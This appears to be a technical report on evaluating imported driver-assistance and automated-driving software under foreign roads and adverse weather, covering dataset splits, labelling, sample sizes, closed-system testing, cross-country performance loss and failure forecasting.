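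Adding artificial weather to images costs much less than waiting for a storm. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested how well it substitutes for real weather in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They scored many Cityscapes-trained models on both artificially altered images and the real images in ACDC. Across models, the correlation between the average artificial score and the average real score was 0.76, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. It was 0.87 for snow alone, but only 0.35 for fog and 0.27 between altered brightness and real night.

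Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that researchers no longer need to photograph such conditions, which seems too strong. A high correlation means that models which do well in artificial snow also tend to do well in real snow, so it helps in choosing between models. But an authority is usually assessing one system and needs to know how often it fails, which the correlation doesn't show. For fog and night, even the choice between models would be unreliable.

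Artificial scenes are more useful for questions that testers cannot answer on real roads. *SnowyLane* (2025) provides 80,000 generated frames of rural roads, in summer and at three levels of snow cover, half with roadside marker posts and half without. Testers can use them to measure how much the posts help a lane detector when snow hides the lane markings. Developers can also train on artificial weather and reserve real weather for testing, as in *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2022), which tested its detectors on 2,512 frames of real light snowfall and 1,404 of heavy snowfall.

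### Splitting by street

A developer normally divides recordings into a training set, a validation set for choosing settings, and a test set. Assigning frames to these sets at random would ruin the test because consecutive frames are so similar. CADC's labelled frames are about 0.3 seconds apart, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels only 4 metres. If one frame were used for training and the next for testing, the model would be tested on a scene it had practically seen already. This is a form of leakage, in which the model receives information during training that it would not normally have in use. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) recommends separating the sets by location, time and features.

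Keeping each drive whole prevents neighbouring frames from ending up in both the training and test sets, but two drives may still pass along the same street. Lilja and colleagues (2023), in *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, measured the effect on online mapping, where a network draws the lane dividers, road edges and pedestrian crossings around the car from its sensor data. They examined nuScenes, whose 1,000 short drives cover only about 5 km² of Boston and Singapore. In the original split, 79% of the validation samples and 86% of the test samples lay within 5 metres of a training sample.

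Dividing nuScenes by street reduced the overlap between training and test locations to about 1%. After retraining on this split, the mean average precision of MapTRv2, a leading camera-based model, fell from 72.7 to 26.2 out of 100. On Argoverse 2, a larger dataset from six American cities whose original split had about half as much overlap as that of nuScenes, dividing by street lowered its score from 65.3 to 55.2. When the test cities were absent from training, the score averaged 45.5. About half of the total loss on Argoverse 2 therefore appeared on new streets in familiar cities.

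There was more direct evidence of memorisation. A model trained on the original nuScenes division correctly drew a side road that none of its camera images showed, presumably because it recognised the place. Using four times as many frames from the same drives raised MapTRv2's nuScenes score by up to 24.9 points under the original division, but by at most 0.7 under the new one. The ranking of the models hardly changed between the two divisions, so the old benchmark was still fairly good for choosing between them, but useless for estimating how well any of them would work on an unfamiliar street.

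Memorizing a street isn't always a fault, since the system may drive better there. A vendor that collects data from its customers' cars may have recordings of most busy roads. But memorization will help little on a quiet road that no customer has driven, or on one where workers have moved the lanes since the last recording. An authority should report results separately for familiar and unfamiliar streets when it can find out which are which.

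ACDC offers a good rule for splitting the data. Sakaridis and colleagues divided locations the same way for all four conditions, so a street that appears in training in fog never appears in the test in snow. They also chose images from the same recording only if they were at least 20 seconds or 50 metres apart. An authority testing an imported system controls only the test side of this division, so it has to ask where the vendor collected its training data.

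### Labels and metrics

Labelling takes more work in bad weather because annotators can't see everything in the images. ACDC's annotators first labelled what they could identify from the adverse image alone. They then used a clear-weather image of the same place and the original video to fill in the gaps, such as a road surface under snow. The pixels that changed between the two stages show what the annotators could not identify from the adverse image. A tester can use them to distinguish a system that missed a visible pedestrian from one that missed a pedestrian the annotators couldn't identify from that image either, though both failures matter on the road. Labelling took an average of 3.3 hours per image and about 13,200 hours in total, which is nearly eight years of work for one full-time annotator.

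Choosing the object classes for a test set requires local knowledge. ACDC scores only the 19 Cityscapes classes. If an Australian authority copied that list, failing to detect kangaroos would not lower a system's score. Varma and colleagues used 34 classes for India, including one for drivable ground beside the road, and CADC has labels for snowploughs and horse-drawn buggies. For traffic-rule scenes, two local experts should independently label the correct manoeuvre before anyone runs the system.

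The tester should also fix the metric before any results can influence the choice. Recall, the share of real objects that the system finds, is not enough by itself. A detector could reach 100% by reporting pedestrians everywhere, and a car would then brake needlessly, so the plan needs a limit on false alarms. It should also state by what distance the system must have found an object, because a late detection is of little use. Shifts shows how much the choice of metric matters. Its baseline has an error of 0.83 metres on Moscow scenes when the metric counts only the best of the proposed paths, but a car has to act before anyone knows which path is best. When the metric weights the paths by the model's confidence, the error is 1.10 metres.

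### How many objects and how many drives

Suppose a system finds about 90% of pedestrians, and the authority wants to measure this recall to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence. If each pedestrian were an independent trial, the number needed would be

n = z²·p(1 − p) / d² = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.02² ≈ 865,

where p is the expected recall, d is the margin of error and z = 1.96 is the value that corresponds to 95% confidence.

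Labeled objects from the same drive are not independent, because they share the same light and the same dirty lens, and many are one object labeled in successive frames. All 75 of CADC's horse-and-buggy labels belong to one stationary buggy, and 69% of its 281,941 car labels are on parked cars. The intra-drive correlation, ρ, measures how similar outcomes are within a drive. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the system always finds either everything or nothing in a drive. With m objects per drive, the required number of objects is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which survey statisticians call the design effect.

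With 20 objects per drive and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. The authority then needs about 4,150 labelled objects from about 208 drives. The table shows the results for other numbers of objects per drive.

| Objects labelled per drive | Design effect | Objects needed | Drives needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 865 | 865 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 1,556 | 312 |
| 20 | 4.8 | 4,149 | 208 |
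| 100 | 20.8 | 17,979 | 180 |

Going from 20 to 100 objects per drive more than quadruples the labelling but reduces the number of drives needed by only 28. The test set needs at least 173 drives, however many objects the annotators label in each. By the same reasoning, CADC's 75 drives are worth at most 375 independent objects at this correlation, which gives a margin of about 3 points despite the large number of labels. The real margin would probably be wider, since drives on the same day also resemble one another.

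The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, and the number of drives needed depends heavily on it. At 0.4, the authority would need 372 drives with 20 objects each. A pilot of a few dozen drives can provide a rough estimate of the correlation before the main collection starts.

These numbers apply to each slice that needs its own score. The sample specification for Finland has four winter surfaces, so a margin of 2 points would require 832 drives in total, while a margin of 5 points would require 136, or 34 per surface. An authority with one winter for testing might accept the wider margin on most surfaces and use the remaining drives on those where a pedestrian the system misses is most likely to be hit.

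### Running a closed system on the recordings

Even with a perfect test set, an outside tester can rarely run a production system on it. The software normally runs on a locked computer in the car and needs images from particular cameras, in fixed positions and at a fixed frame rate, along with the car's speed and steering angle. ACDC provides images from one action camera, and CADC's eight cameras were on a research car. A car on sale also doesn't usually export a list of the pedestrians it has detected, so the tester has to rely on its steering, its braking and a simplified picture on the dashboard.

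Recordings made with a different sensor cause problems even for research models with public code. Yang and Bos could run their KITTI-trained detectors directly on the Michigan recordings because both datasets were made with 64-beam lidars. CADC was recorded with a 32-beam lidar, so they first had to train the detectors further on half of that dataset. A vendor that did the same with a production system would no longer be testing the version it sells. Without the extra training, the sensor mismatch alone could lower the score, as it did for the detector that Zhu and colleagues tested.

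Log replay avoids the mismatch by using recordings from the vendor's own model of car. The vendor or the authority drives the local routes with full logging on, and the vendor later runs the software on the logs and returns its outputs for scoring. This works well for detection but less well for driving decisions, because the recording doesn't change in response to the software. If the software would have braked earlier than the human driver did, the next frame still shows the view from a car that hadn't yet braked, and after a second or two the comparison means little.

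In sensor injection, engineers disconnect the cameras from the car's computer and feed the computer recorded or simulated signals instead. This lets them test the unmodified production software on scenes too dangerous to stage on a public road, such as a child running out on black ice. With a simulator, the scene can also respond to the car's steering and braking. Testers need the vendor's signal formats and often its security keys. They must also closely reproduce the timing of all the sensors, or the software may report a fault and shut down.

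Neural rendering lets testers reuse recordings from other cars. A network learns a three-dimensional model of a recorded street and then produces the images that differently placed cameras would have captured. It can also show the view from a path that the original car didn't take, but the images become less reliable further from the recorded path. Falling snow and wet reflections are hard to reconstruct because they change from frame to frame. A tester should therefore run the system on some real recordings and on rendered copies of the same drives. If recall differs by 5 points between them, the rendering alone could explain a 3-point loss in other rendered scenes.

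All three methods depend on the vendor's cooperation. Without it, the authority can only drive the finished car and record what it does.

### Locking the set and replacing it

Before the first run, the authority should freeze the list of recordings, the labels, the metric and the pass mark. It can compute a cryptographic hash of these files, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character, and deposit the code with a third party. Neither side can then remove an unfavourable drive unnoticed after seeing the results.

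Keeping a test set secret takes more than withholding its labels. Sakaridis and colleagues published ACDC's 2,000 test images without the labels, which is standard practice for benchmarks. This deters researchers from training on the test set, but a company with money at stake could pay people to label the images again. It could also use the scores to choose among versions of its software. If a vendor submits 20 equally good versions to a test with a margin of 2 points, and chance affects each score independently, the best will on average score about 1.9 points too high, which uses up nearly all of the margin. The real inflation would be smaller because versions of the same software tend to fail on the same objects, but the authority should still limit the number of attempts and report only pass or fail on the secret part.

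Once developers train on a dataset, its scores no longer show how a system copes with something unfamiliar. HRNet's score on ACDC rose from 35.3 to 75.0 after training on the 1,600 images in ACDC's training set. In *ReaLiTy and LADS* (2026), a car detector scored 6.8 on CADC's snow after training on clear KITTI data and 47.9 after training on CADC, although the different lidars probably account for part of that gap. Much of the improvement may be real progress with snow, but some may come from learning one camera or a few Canadian streets, and testing on the original dataset can't separate the two. Training on the dataset can also change how models rank. RefineNet, an older model, beat HRNet on ACDC by 43.7 to 35.3 when both had trained on clear images, but lost by 65.3 to 75.0 after both had trained on ACDC.

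A published test set becomes less reliable once vendors train on it, and production vendors rarely disclose whether they have. The authority can keep its test routes secret but publish its specification and a few sample drives, so that vendors know what to prepare for and can challenge mistakes in the labels. Each winter it can record new drives and run one unchanged system on both the old and new sets to check whether the new one is harder. It can then release the old set for training, which gives every vendor some of the local data its system lacked.

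## How much performance is lost across countries and weather

Researchers measure the loss from a move abroad by comparing a model's score on a foreign test set either with its score at home or with the score of a locally trained model on the same foreign test. The two methods can give very different results. In the lidar study by Wang and colleagues, a detector trained on KITTI, the dataset from around Karlsruhe, scored 82.5 out of 100 at home and 13.3 on nuScenes, which comes from Boston and Singapore, a loss of 69 points. But a detector trained on nuScenes scored only 38.1 there, possibly because the dataset's single 32-beam lidar records few laser points from each car. Foreign training therefore accounts for about 25 of the 69 points, and the rest reflects a harder test. The comparison with a local model is more useful to an importer, but several of the experiments below include only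 the comparison with the home score.

These experiments, too, used research models and not driver-assistance systems on sale.

### Car sizes

The detectors in the lidar study draw a three-dimensional box around each car. A box counts as correct only if its overlap with the true box (intersection over union, by volume) is above 0.7. Average precision, the score quoted above, is higher when a detector finds more of the cars with fewer false alarms.

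Wang and colleagues trained the same detector on each of five datasets and tested every version on all five. The largest gap appeared when they tested the KITTI-trained version on Waymo's dataset from Phoenix, Mountain View and San Francisco. On fully visible cars within 30 metres, it scored 11.9, against 85.3 for the Waymo-trained version. On KITTI, the Waymo-trained version scored 13.1, against 82.5 for the KITTI-trained version. Detectors can also lose accuracy within one country. A detector trained on recordings from Palo Alto, which borders Mountain View, scored 64.7 on Waymo's data, about 21 points below the Waymo-trained version. The two datasets used different lidars, which may explain part of this gap.

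The foreign detectors had found most of the cars but drew boxes of the wrong size, because they had learned the typical size of cars in their training data. When the researchers lowered the required overlap to 0.4, detectors trained elsewhere did about as well on KITTI as the local one. If a box lies entirely inside the true one but is only 12% too small in every dimension, the overlap is 0.88³ ≈ 0.68, and the car counts as missed. Measured from above, which ignores height, the overlap is 0.88² ≈ 0.77, and the same box passes. This probably helps explain why the German detector's score on Waymo's data was so much better from above, at 45.2.

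To find out how much of the gap came from size, Wang and colleagues replaced the size of each detected box with the true one and left its position and angle alone. The score rose from 11.9 to 77.1, so size accounts for 65 of the 73 missing points. A developer doesn't know the true size of every car on the road but can get the local average from sales figures or a vehicle register. They therefore enlarged the cars in the German recordings, along with the lidar points on them, by the difference between the German and local averages. After further training on these altered scenes, the detector scored 53.3.

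A simpler method, adding the average difference to every box the detector drew, raised the score only to 16.2. From the United States to Germany, it lowered the score from 13.1 to 3.9. The detector already partly adjusts its boxes to the cars it measures, so a fixed addition overcorrects.

Misjudging a vehicle's size matters more for overtaking than for braking. Braking behind a pickup depends on the distance to its rear, which the sensors measure directly. Overtaking also depends on where the pickup's front is, and a system trained on compact cars may place it a metre too near. A test for an authority should therefore report position errors and size errors separately, because a single average precision score combines them.

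### Minibuses and motorcycles

A camera-based model can also outline a vehicle well but give it the wrong name. Nair, Tokas and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Classification Drives Geographic Bias in Street Scene Segmentation*. They took models trained on Cityscapes, the street images from Germany and neighbouring countries, and tested them on 10,547 images from the Mapillary Vistas dataset, taken on six continents. Most of the models performed instance segmentation, which means outlining each object separately and naming its class.

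The researchers matched each real object with the model's outline of the right class that overlapped it most, then averaged these overlaps, counting a missed object as zero. They avoided the usual pass mark of 0.5 because it would hide differences among poor results. Under that pass mark, a model with overlaps of about 0.1 in Africa and 0.35 in Asia would score zero in both.

They then scored the same outputs again after merging classes that the models often confused. Cars, buses and trucks became one class, motorcycles and bicycles another, and pedestrians and riders a third. Merging removes the loss from confusing classes within a group, but not the loss from badly drawn outlines. The table gives the results for one model, OneFormer with a Swin-L image network.

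| Object | Europe | Africa | Europe, classes merged | Africa, classes merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Car | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Bus | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Truck | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Motorcycle | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| Rider | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Bicycle | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

Minibuses are common in Africa, and the model often labelled them as cars. Merging the classes cuts the difference between Europe and Africa for buses from 0.26 to 0.02. Many motorcycles in Africa and Asia have thin wheels and look like European bicycles, but merging removes slightly less than half the difference for motorcycles. For trucks and riders, merging removes less than a third.

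Nair and colleagues conclude that classification is the main source of the bias, which seems too strong except for buses. They measure bias as the standard deviation of the scores across continents divided by the mean score. For this model's outlines, merging reduced it by 90% for buses, but by only 47% for riders, 39% for motorcycles, 37% for trucks and 10% for bicycles. The African figures also come from only 154 images, with 80 buses and 24 bicycles. In one older detector, Faster-RCNN, merging made the bus scores vary more across continents, because it improved the African score more than the European one.

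Nair and colleagues recommend coarser classes, such as "four-wheeler", to anyone who uses a European model elsewhere without adapting it. This would work well for emergency braking, because the car should brake for a minibus whatever class it assigns, but less well for prediction if motorcycles and bicycles share a class. In two seconds, a motorcycle at 50 km/h covers 28 metres and a bicycle at 15 km/h covers 8, so a car that plans for a bicycle may pull out too late. The class matters most just after a vehicle appears, before the car has tracked it long enough to measure its speed. The study leaves out traffic signs and traffic lights, which the datasets do not label as separate objects, though these are among the things most likely to differ between countries.

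### Moving only the cameras

Both of these studies mix differences between places with differences between sensors. Embacher, Holtz and colleagues, several of whom work for Mercedes-Benz, separated the two in a simulator in *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (2025). They recorded every scene in their dataset, CamShift, with two sets of six cameras at once, so the streets, traffic and light are identical. Both sets use the same lenses, but one is positioned as on an SUV and the other as on a subcompact car. The subcompact's cameras are 50 cm lower, 90 cm closer together from front to back and 20 cm closer from side to side.

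They trained six detectors on one set of cameras and tested them on the other. Mean average precision fell by 19.6 points on average, and the drop was about the same in both directions. The table shows the scores on the subcompact's cameras, out of 100.

| Detector | Trained on subcompact images | Trained on SUV images | Trained on SUV images re-rendered for the subcompact |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer | 61.1 | 50.8 | 52.1 |
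| BEVFormer-S | 56.6 | 48.8 | 50.6 |
| BEVDet | 41.9 | 29.4 | 29.5 |
| DETR3D | 46.1 | 29.7 | 43.1 |
| PETR | 43.6 | 14.9 | 35.1 |
| StreamPETR | 52.7 | 17.3 | 44.8 |

StreamPETR performs better than DETR3D with the cameras it was trained on, but much worse with the other car's. The two BEVFormer versions lose the least performance when the cameras change. They keep a fixed grid of positions on the ground around the car and use the known camera geometry to calculate where each position appears in the images. PETR and StreamPETR instead start from a list of possible objects and refine their positions step by step. Embacher and colleagues think these refinements become tuned to the training cameras. Using several successive frames, as StreamPETR and the full BEVFormer do, did not reduce the loss.

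The last column shows a remedy that needs no new driving. The researchers used neural rendering to convert the SUV recordings to the subcompact's viewpoint and trained the detectors on the results. The average loss on the subcompact fell from 18.5 points to 7.8, though BEVDet gained almost nothing. Rendering itself causes a loss of about 5 points because the images lose detail, so this method probably can't close the whole gap.

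Training does not fully compensate for a low camera. Even with matching training images, the detectors averaged 3.4 points lower on the subcompact, because other vehicles block more of its view. An authority that has tested a system on a supplier's SUV therefore still needs results from the small car that uses the same software.

### Planning in another city

Some end-to-end planners lose accuracy as sharply as detectors do. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained the SparseDrive planner only on the Boston part of nuScenes and tested it in three districts of Singapore, where traffic keeps left. Path error is again the average distance from the human driver's path, and the collision rate is the share of planned paths that would have hit another road user.

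| Test area | Path error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | 0.01% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.10% |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.45% |
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 0.51% |

The path errors in Queenstown and One-North are nearly equal, but the collision rate in One-North is four and a half times as high. A vendor that reported only path error would hide this difference. Collisions are counted by testing each plan against recorded traffic. On the road, the car would replan before most of them and other road users would react, so the collision rate doesn't measure how often the car would crash. A car that planned twice a second and crashed on 0.51% of its plans would crash about 37 times an hour.

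The Boston baseline may also be too high, because the overlap that Lilja and colleagues found between training and test locations in nuScenes means a planner may have trained on the streets where it is tested. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) gives an example from a wide Boston junction with no lane markings. Two planners whose training data included drives across this junction follow the path of those drives, and both score 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the training and test streets are separate, one planner turns right, leaves the drivable area and scores 0, while the other drifts left but still scores 0.84. These are single scenes picked as illustrations, but they suggest that some of the apparent loss between Boston and Singapore would also appear on an unfamiliar street in Boston.

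The measured loss also varies between studies. *RoCA* (2025) also moved SparseDrive from Boston to Singapore, and without any adaptation it reports a collision rate of 0.114% and a path error of 0.544 metres, about half as large as in the three districts. Differences in training or scoring rules presumably explain the gap, but an authority could not tell from two such figures which vendor's system loses less performance in a new country. RoCA also added a statistical module during training on Boston data, which cut the path error to 0.492 metres and the collision rate to 0.096% without using any Singapore data.

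*CityGen* (2026) proposes a better baseline for such comparisons. Its benchmark trains detection, segmentation and planning models on Singapore alone, tests them on Boston, and compares them with reference models trained on both cities. The difference in performance between the two sets of models shows roughly how much Boston data would have helped.

Moving a system between two places can hurt its performance more in one direction than in the other. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (2025) trained simulated driving agents on either nuPlan, a dataset from four cities, or a more varied dataset from Waymo, then tested them on the other. On Waymo's roads, agents trained on nuPlan reached their goals less often and left the road more often than agents trained on Waymo's data. Agents trained on Waymo's data also earned lower rewards after the move,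 but they left nuPlan's roads less often than agents trained on nuPlan did. An imported system may therefore beat a local one in some respects if its training was varied enough. The number of countries or road types in a vendor's data may be a better guide to this than the number of kilometres.

The loss almost disappeared in one study of driving policies trained by self-play, in which simulated cars learn by driving among each other, without human examples. *TerraZero* (2026) trained five such policies, each on the roads of a different dataset, and tested all of them on every dataset. Average realism, which measures how closely the driving resembles that of real vehicles, ranged only from 0.720 to 0.731 across the policies, and average safety from 0.722 to 0.740. No policy did consistently better on the roads it was trained on.

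These policies learned from simulated traffic, so they did not have to interpret images of foreign streets or imitate foreign drivers. Their results suggest that following a road and avoiding other vehicles are much the same task everywhere, and that a large part of the loss in camera-based planners comes from perception and from habits copied from human drivers. This evidence is indirect. The safety test replayed recorded traffic that could not react, so a policy that misjudged how local drivers respond might not have lost points.

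### Describing the road and deciding what to do

Some newer driving software uses vision-language models, which take in images and answer in text. These models can name a hazard, describe a scene and propose a manoeuvre, so one test can compare how well each ability transfers. In *ScenePilot-4K*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained a small vision-language model on 200,000 question-and-answer samples from Chinese driving videos and tested it on 100,000 samples from each of four other regions. They trained another version only on countries that drive on the right and tested it on countries that drive on the left. The last row of the table shows results for the same model trained and tested on a mixture of regions. All scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

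| Training region | Test region | Scene description | Risk level | Driving decision | Path | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Europe | 92.6 | 75.3 | 12.7 | 75.3 | 67.5 |
| China | Japan and South Korea | 92.5 | 71.0 | 12.8 | 75.4 | 67.2 |
| China | United States | 92.7 | 74.8 | 11.7 | 81.2 | 68.5 |
| China | Other countries | 92.0 | 70.1 | 12.7 | 84.7 | 70.3 |
| Right-hand traffic | Left-hand traffic | 93.7 | 78.8 | 11.0 | 79.0 | 68.6 |
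| Mixed | Mixed | 93.7 | 78.7 | 29.5 | 53.1 | 65.4 |

Scene description accuracy hardly changes from row to row, but driving decisions are right less than half as often abroad as in the mixed test. Each decision combines a change of speed (accelerate, brake or hold) with a direction (left, right or straight on). If the model must get both right, there are nine possible answers. Random guessing would then succeed 11% of the time, and the model trained in China does barely better.

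The overall score is nevertheless higher abroad than in the mixed test. Decisions make up only 8% of it, so a 17-point fall in the decision score lowers the overall score by less than one and a half points, and higher path scores more than offset that. Wang, Chu and colleagues describe the narrow range of overall scores as strong geographic generalisation, but an authority that relied on the overall score would approve a model that gets about seven in eight manoeuvres wrong.

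The figures also need caution in the other direction. The Chinese model was not tested on Chinese roads, so the 17-point difference reflects different test sets as well as different training. The higher path scores abroad suggest that the foreign clips were easier in some respects. A larger model from the same family wrote the reference descriptions used as correct answers, so a score of 93 shows agreement with that model, which could misread a foreign scene in the same way. The scoring also ignores relations between objects, so it would not penalise a description that placed a pedestrian on the wrong side of a bus.

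The reference decisions came from the camera's estimated motion, with a threshold so low that a car gaining about 0.5 km/h each second counts as accelerating. Many of the model's mistakes may therefore be disagreements over tiny changes in speed. The difference between description and decision is probably real, since the mixed model was scored against the same thresholds and got 29.5, but its exact size is unreliable.

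### Changing sides of the road

Wang, Chu and colleagues attribute the low decision score in left-hand traffic to the difficulty of adapting to different traffic rules, but their own table gives little support for this. The model trained on right-hand traffic scored 11.0 on left-hand roads. If the side of the road were the main problem, the Chinese model should have scored clearly higher than that in the United States, where traffic also keeps right, but it scored only 11.7. It did slightly better in the combined test for Japan, which drives on the left, and South Korea, which drives on the right.

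One way to adapt a system to left-hand driving is to train it on mirrored video of American roads, in which traffic keeps left. *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering* (2025) tried this with PilotNet, a small network that steers from camera images. When trained only on mirrored American images, the network misinterpreted left-hand roads. Adding a round of training on real left-hand driving improved it considerably, and the share of its attention on features at the left of the road rose from 41% to 53%. Attention is weaker evidence of improvement than steering performance. Mirroring also reverses the lettering on signs and does not account for traffic rules that have no mirror image. The method has not yet been tested at complex urban junctions, where a driver used to the other side would have most trouble.

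Training in simulation can replace some of the local recordings. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) took driving policies trained in Singapore and trained them further in simulation for Boston and Pittsburgh, using the same reward function for both. The retrained policies clearly outperformed the originals without any recorded drives from either American city. A reward function is well suited to adapting a policy to a new city because it can express rules such as "stay on the correct side" and "do not collide" in a few lines. However, it won't cover an unwritten local habit unless someone has noticed it and added it.

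### From a test score to a whole car

A drop in one component's performance can affect the finished car a lot or hardly at all, depending on how long each error lasts. As an invented example, suppose a detector's recall for pedestrians falls from 95% to 80% after a move, and the car brakes too late only if the detector misses a pedestrian in five frames in a row. If misses in successive frames are independent, the chance of late braking rises from about 0.00003% to 0.03%. If the detector misses the same pedestrians in every frame, the chance rises from 5% to 20%. Errors abroad probably tend to persist, because a minibus that looks unlike the German buses a detector was trained on will still look unlike them in the next frame. Test reports should therefore state how long each miss lasted, as well as how many frames it affected.

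Rain and snow worsen the camera image, the tyres' grip and the driver's view at the same time. Only a test of the complete car in that weather, with a driver supervising, measures the combined loss.

### What a little local data repairs

The share of the lost performance that a correction recovers is (s₂ − s₁) / (s₀ − s₁), where s₀ is the score for the local or home baseline, s₁ is the score after the move, and s₂ is the score after the correction. The table applies this formula to the results of Wang and colleagues on lidar, Embacher and colleagues on cameras, and *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* on planning.

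| Move | Baseline | After the move | Correction | After correction | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI to Waymo, cars within 30 m | 85.3 | 11.9 | Average local car size | 53.3 | 56% |
| KITTI to Waymo, cars within 30 m | 85.3 | 11.9 | Ten labelled local scenes | 70.9 | 80% |
| KITTI to Waymo, cars at 50–70 m | 41.1 | 12.0 | Ten labelled local scenes | 24.3 | 42% |
| KITTI to nuScenes, cars within 30 m | 38.1 | 13.3 | Ten labelled local scenes | 21.7 | 34% |
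| SUV to subcompact, StreamPETR | 52.7 | 17.3 | Re-rendered training images | 44.8 | 78% |
| SUV to subcompact, BEVDet | 41.9 | 29.4 | Re-rendered training images | 29.5 | 1% |
| Boston to One-North, path error | 0.61 m | 1.06 m | Adaptation during use | 0.90 m | 36% |
| Boston to Holland Village, path error | 0.61 m | 1.32 m | Adaptation during use | 1.25 m | 10% |

Developers can reduce losses most when they can identify the cause. Car size and camera position, for example, can be measured and corrected for directly. Even then, the same correction recovers 78% of the loss for one detector and almost none for another, so a vendor's claim to have corrected for a new camera position needs to be tested on that vendor's own network.

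Training on labelled local scenes helps even when the cause of a model's errors is unknown, and a model trained abroad is a good starting point. With 20 labelled German scenes, detectors first trained on the Lyft or Waymo data did about as well on KITTI as one trained from scratch on 500. The benefit is smaller for distant cars and sparse lidar data, where there is less to learn from. Adapting to bad weather can require far more labelling. HRNet's improvement on the bad-weather images of ACDC took 1,600 labelled examples, or about 5,300 hours of work at the average labelling time that Sakaridis and colleagues report. Ten scenes would probably not have achieved much, because bad weather alters the whole image in ways that vary from day to day.

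Adaptation during use needs no labels, since the software adjusts the planner as the car drives. It recovered the least performance in Holland Village, the district with the largest loss. It also creates a problem for approval, because a month later the system on the road would no longer be the one the authority tested.

Differences in traffic rules are the hardest to include in the table, because none of the planning scores above show whether a turn was illegal or just poorly executed. A developer could raise those scores with local driving data and still have a car that turns right on red in Belgium, where that is illegal.

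## Predicting failures from regional conditions

If a vendor knows from its home market how often its system fails in rain, snow or fog, and an authority knows how much of its country's driving takes place in each, they could forecast the local failure rate before anyone ships a car. This would cost far less than a winter of test driving. However, the forecast depends on the accuracy of the vendor's failure rates, and vendors tend to have the least data on the conditions that matter most abroad.

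### Reweighting home failures by local exposure

The simplest forecast is a weighted sum:

R = Σ p(s)·r(s),

where p(s) is the local exposure to condition s and r(s) is the rate at which the system failed in that condition at home. A failure can be any event the vendor counts in the same way everywhere, such as an intervention that prevented a collision. The figures in this table are invented.

| Condition | Exposure at home | Exposure abroad | Failures per 10,000 km | Share of the sum at home | Share of the sum abroad |
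|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 85% | 55% | 1 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Rain | 12% | 20% | 2 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Snow | 1% | 20% | 10 | 0.10 | 2.00 |
| Fog | 2% | 5% | 6 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | 1.31 | 3.25 |

The same software fails two and a half times as often abroad. Snow causes 8% of its failures at home and 62% in the new country.

Suppose the vendor's evidence is 100,000 km of home driving, of which only 1,000 km was in snow, where the expected number of failures is one. If the vendor observed exactly one, the 95% Poisson interval (the range of average counts that fit one observed event) runs from 0.025 to 5.57 failures in those 1,000 km, or 0.25 to 56 per 10,000 km. Even if the other three rates were known perfectly, the forecast could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 12.4.

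The vendor might also have seen no failures by luck, which has a 37% chance of happening when one failure is expected. The same calculation would then give 1.21 at home and 1.25 abroad, and the vendor could report in good faith that the move makes almost no difference.

Snow accounts for about 96% of the variance of this forecast, so more driving on dry roads would hardly improve it. If the vendor had seen 25 failures in 25,000 km of driving in snow, the forecast would narrow to between 2.5 and 4.2. With snow on 1% of the kilometres driven at home, the vendor would need 2.5 million km of ordinary driving there to cover that distance in snow.

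### Weighting recordings instead of conditions

Four weather categories leave out most of what differs between two countries. Importance weighting instead gives each home recording x its own weight, w(x) = Q(x)/P(x), the ratio of how common such recordings are locally to how common they are at home. The forecast failure rate is the average of w(x) times the outcome, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The method needs home recordings with known outcomes and local recordings, which don't have to be labelled. In the example above, each kilometre in snow would get a weight of 20 and each dry kilometre 0.65.

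Engineers have no formula for the probability of a camera image, so they estimate the ratio indirectly, often by training a classifier to tell local recordings from home ones. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both and gives a recording a probability c of being local, the recording's weight is c/(1 − c).

Uneven weights make the data less informative. Statisticians measure this loss with the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which is the number of equally weighted observations that would be about as informative. With the example's weights, 100,000 km driven at home have an effective sample size of only about 21,000 km.

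*Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) applied importance weighting to real road tests of automated vehicles. It compared driving logs in a compressed representation learned by a neural network. This revealed differences between weeks: more U-turns on the test routes, more large vehicles cutting in, and temporary roadworks that slowed the cars. After weighting, results from one period predicted those from two later periods with relative errors of 0.96% and 0.50%.

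Those errors are very small, but both periods belong to one test programme, and nearly everything in the later weeks had presumably also occurred in the first. Some recordings from another country have no counterpart in the home data. If the home data include no hopping kangaroos, for example, P(x) is zero for a recording of one, and no finite weight can correct for the missing data.

### Two forecasts from the same footage

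Importance weighting also assumes covariate shift, in which the correct response to each input stays the same. Unlabelled footage cannot confirm this. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that, without restrictions on the model, its local accuracy can be determined only if the home data, the local inputs and the assumed kind of shift together uniquely determine the correct local answers. No single method therefore works for every kind of shift.

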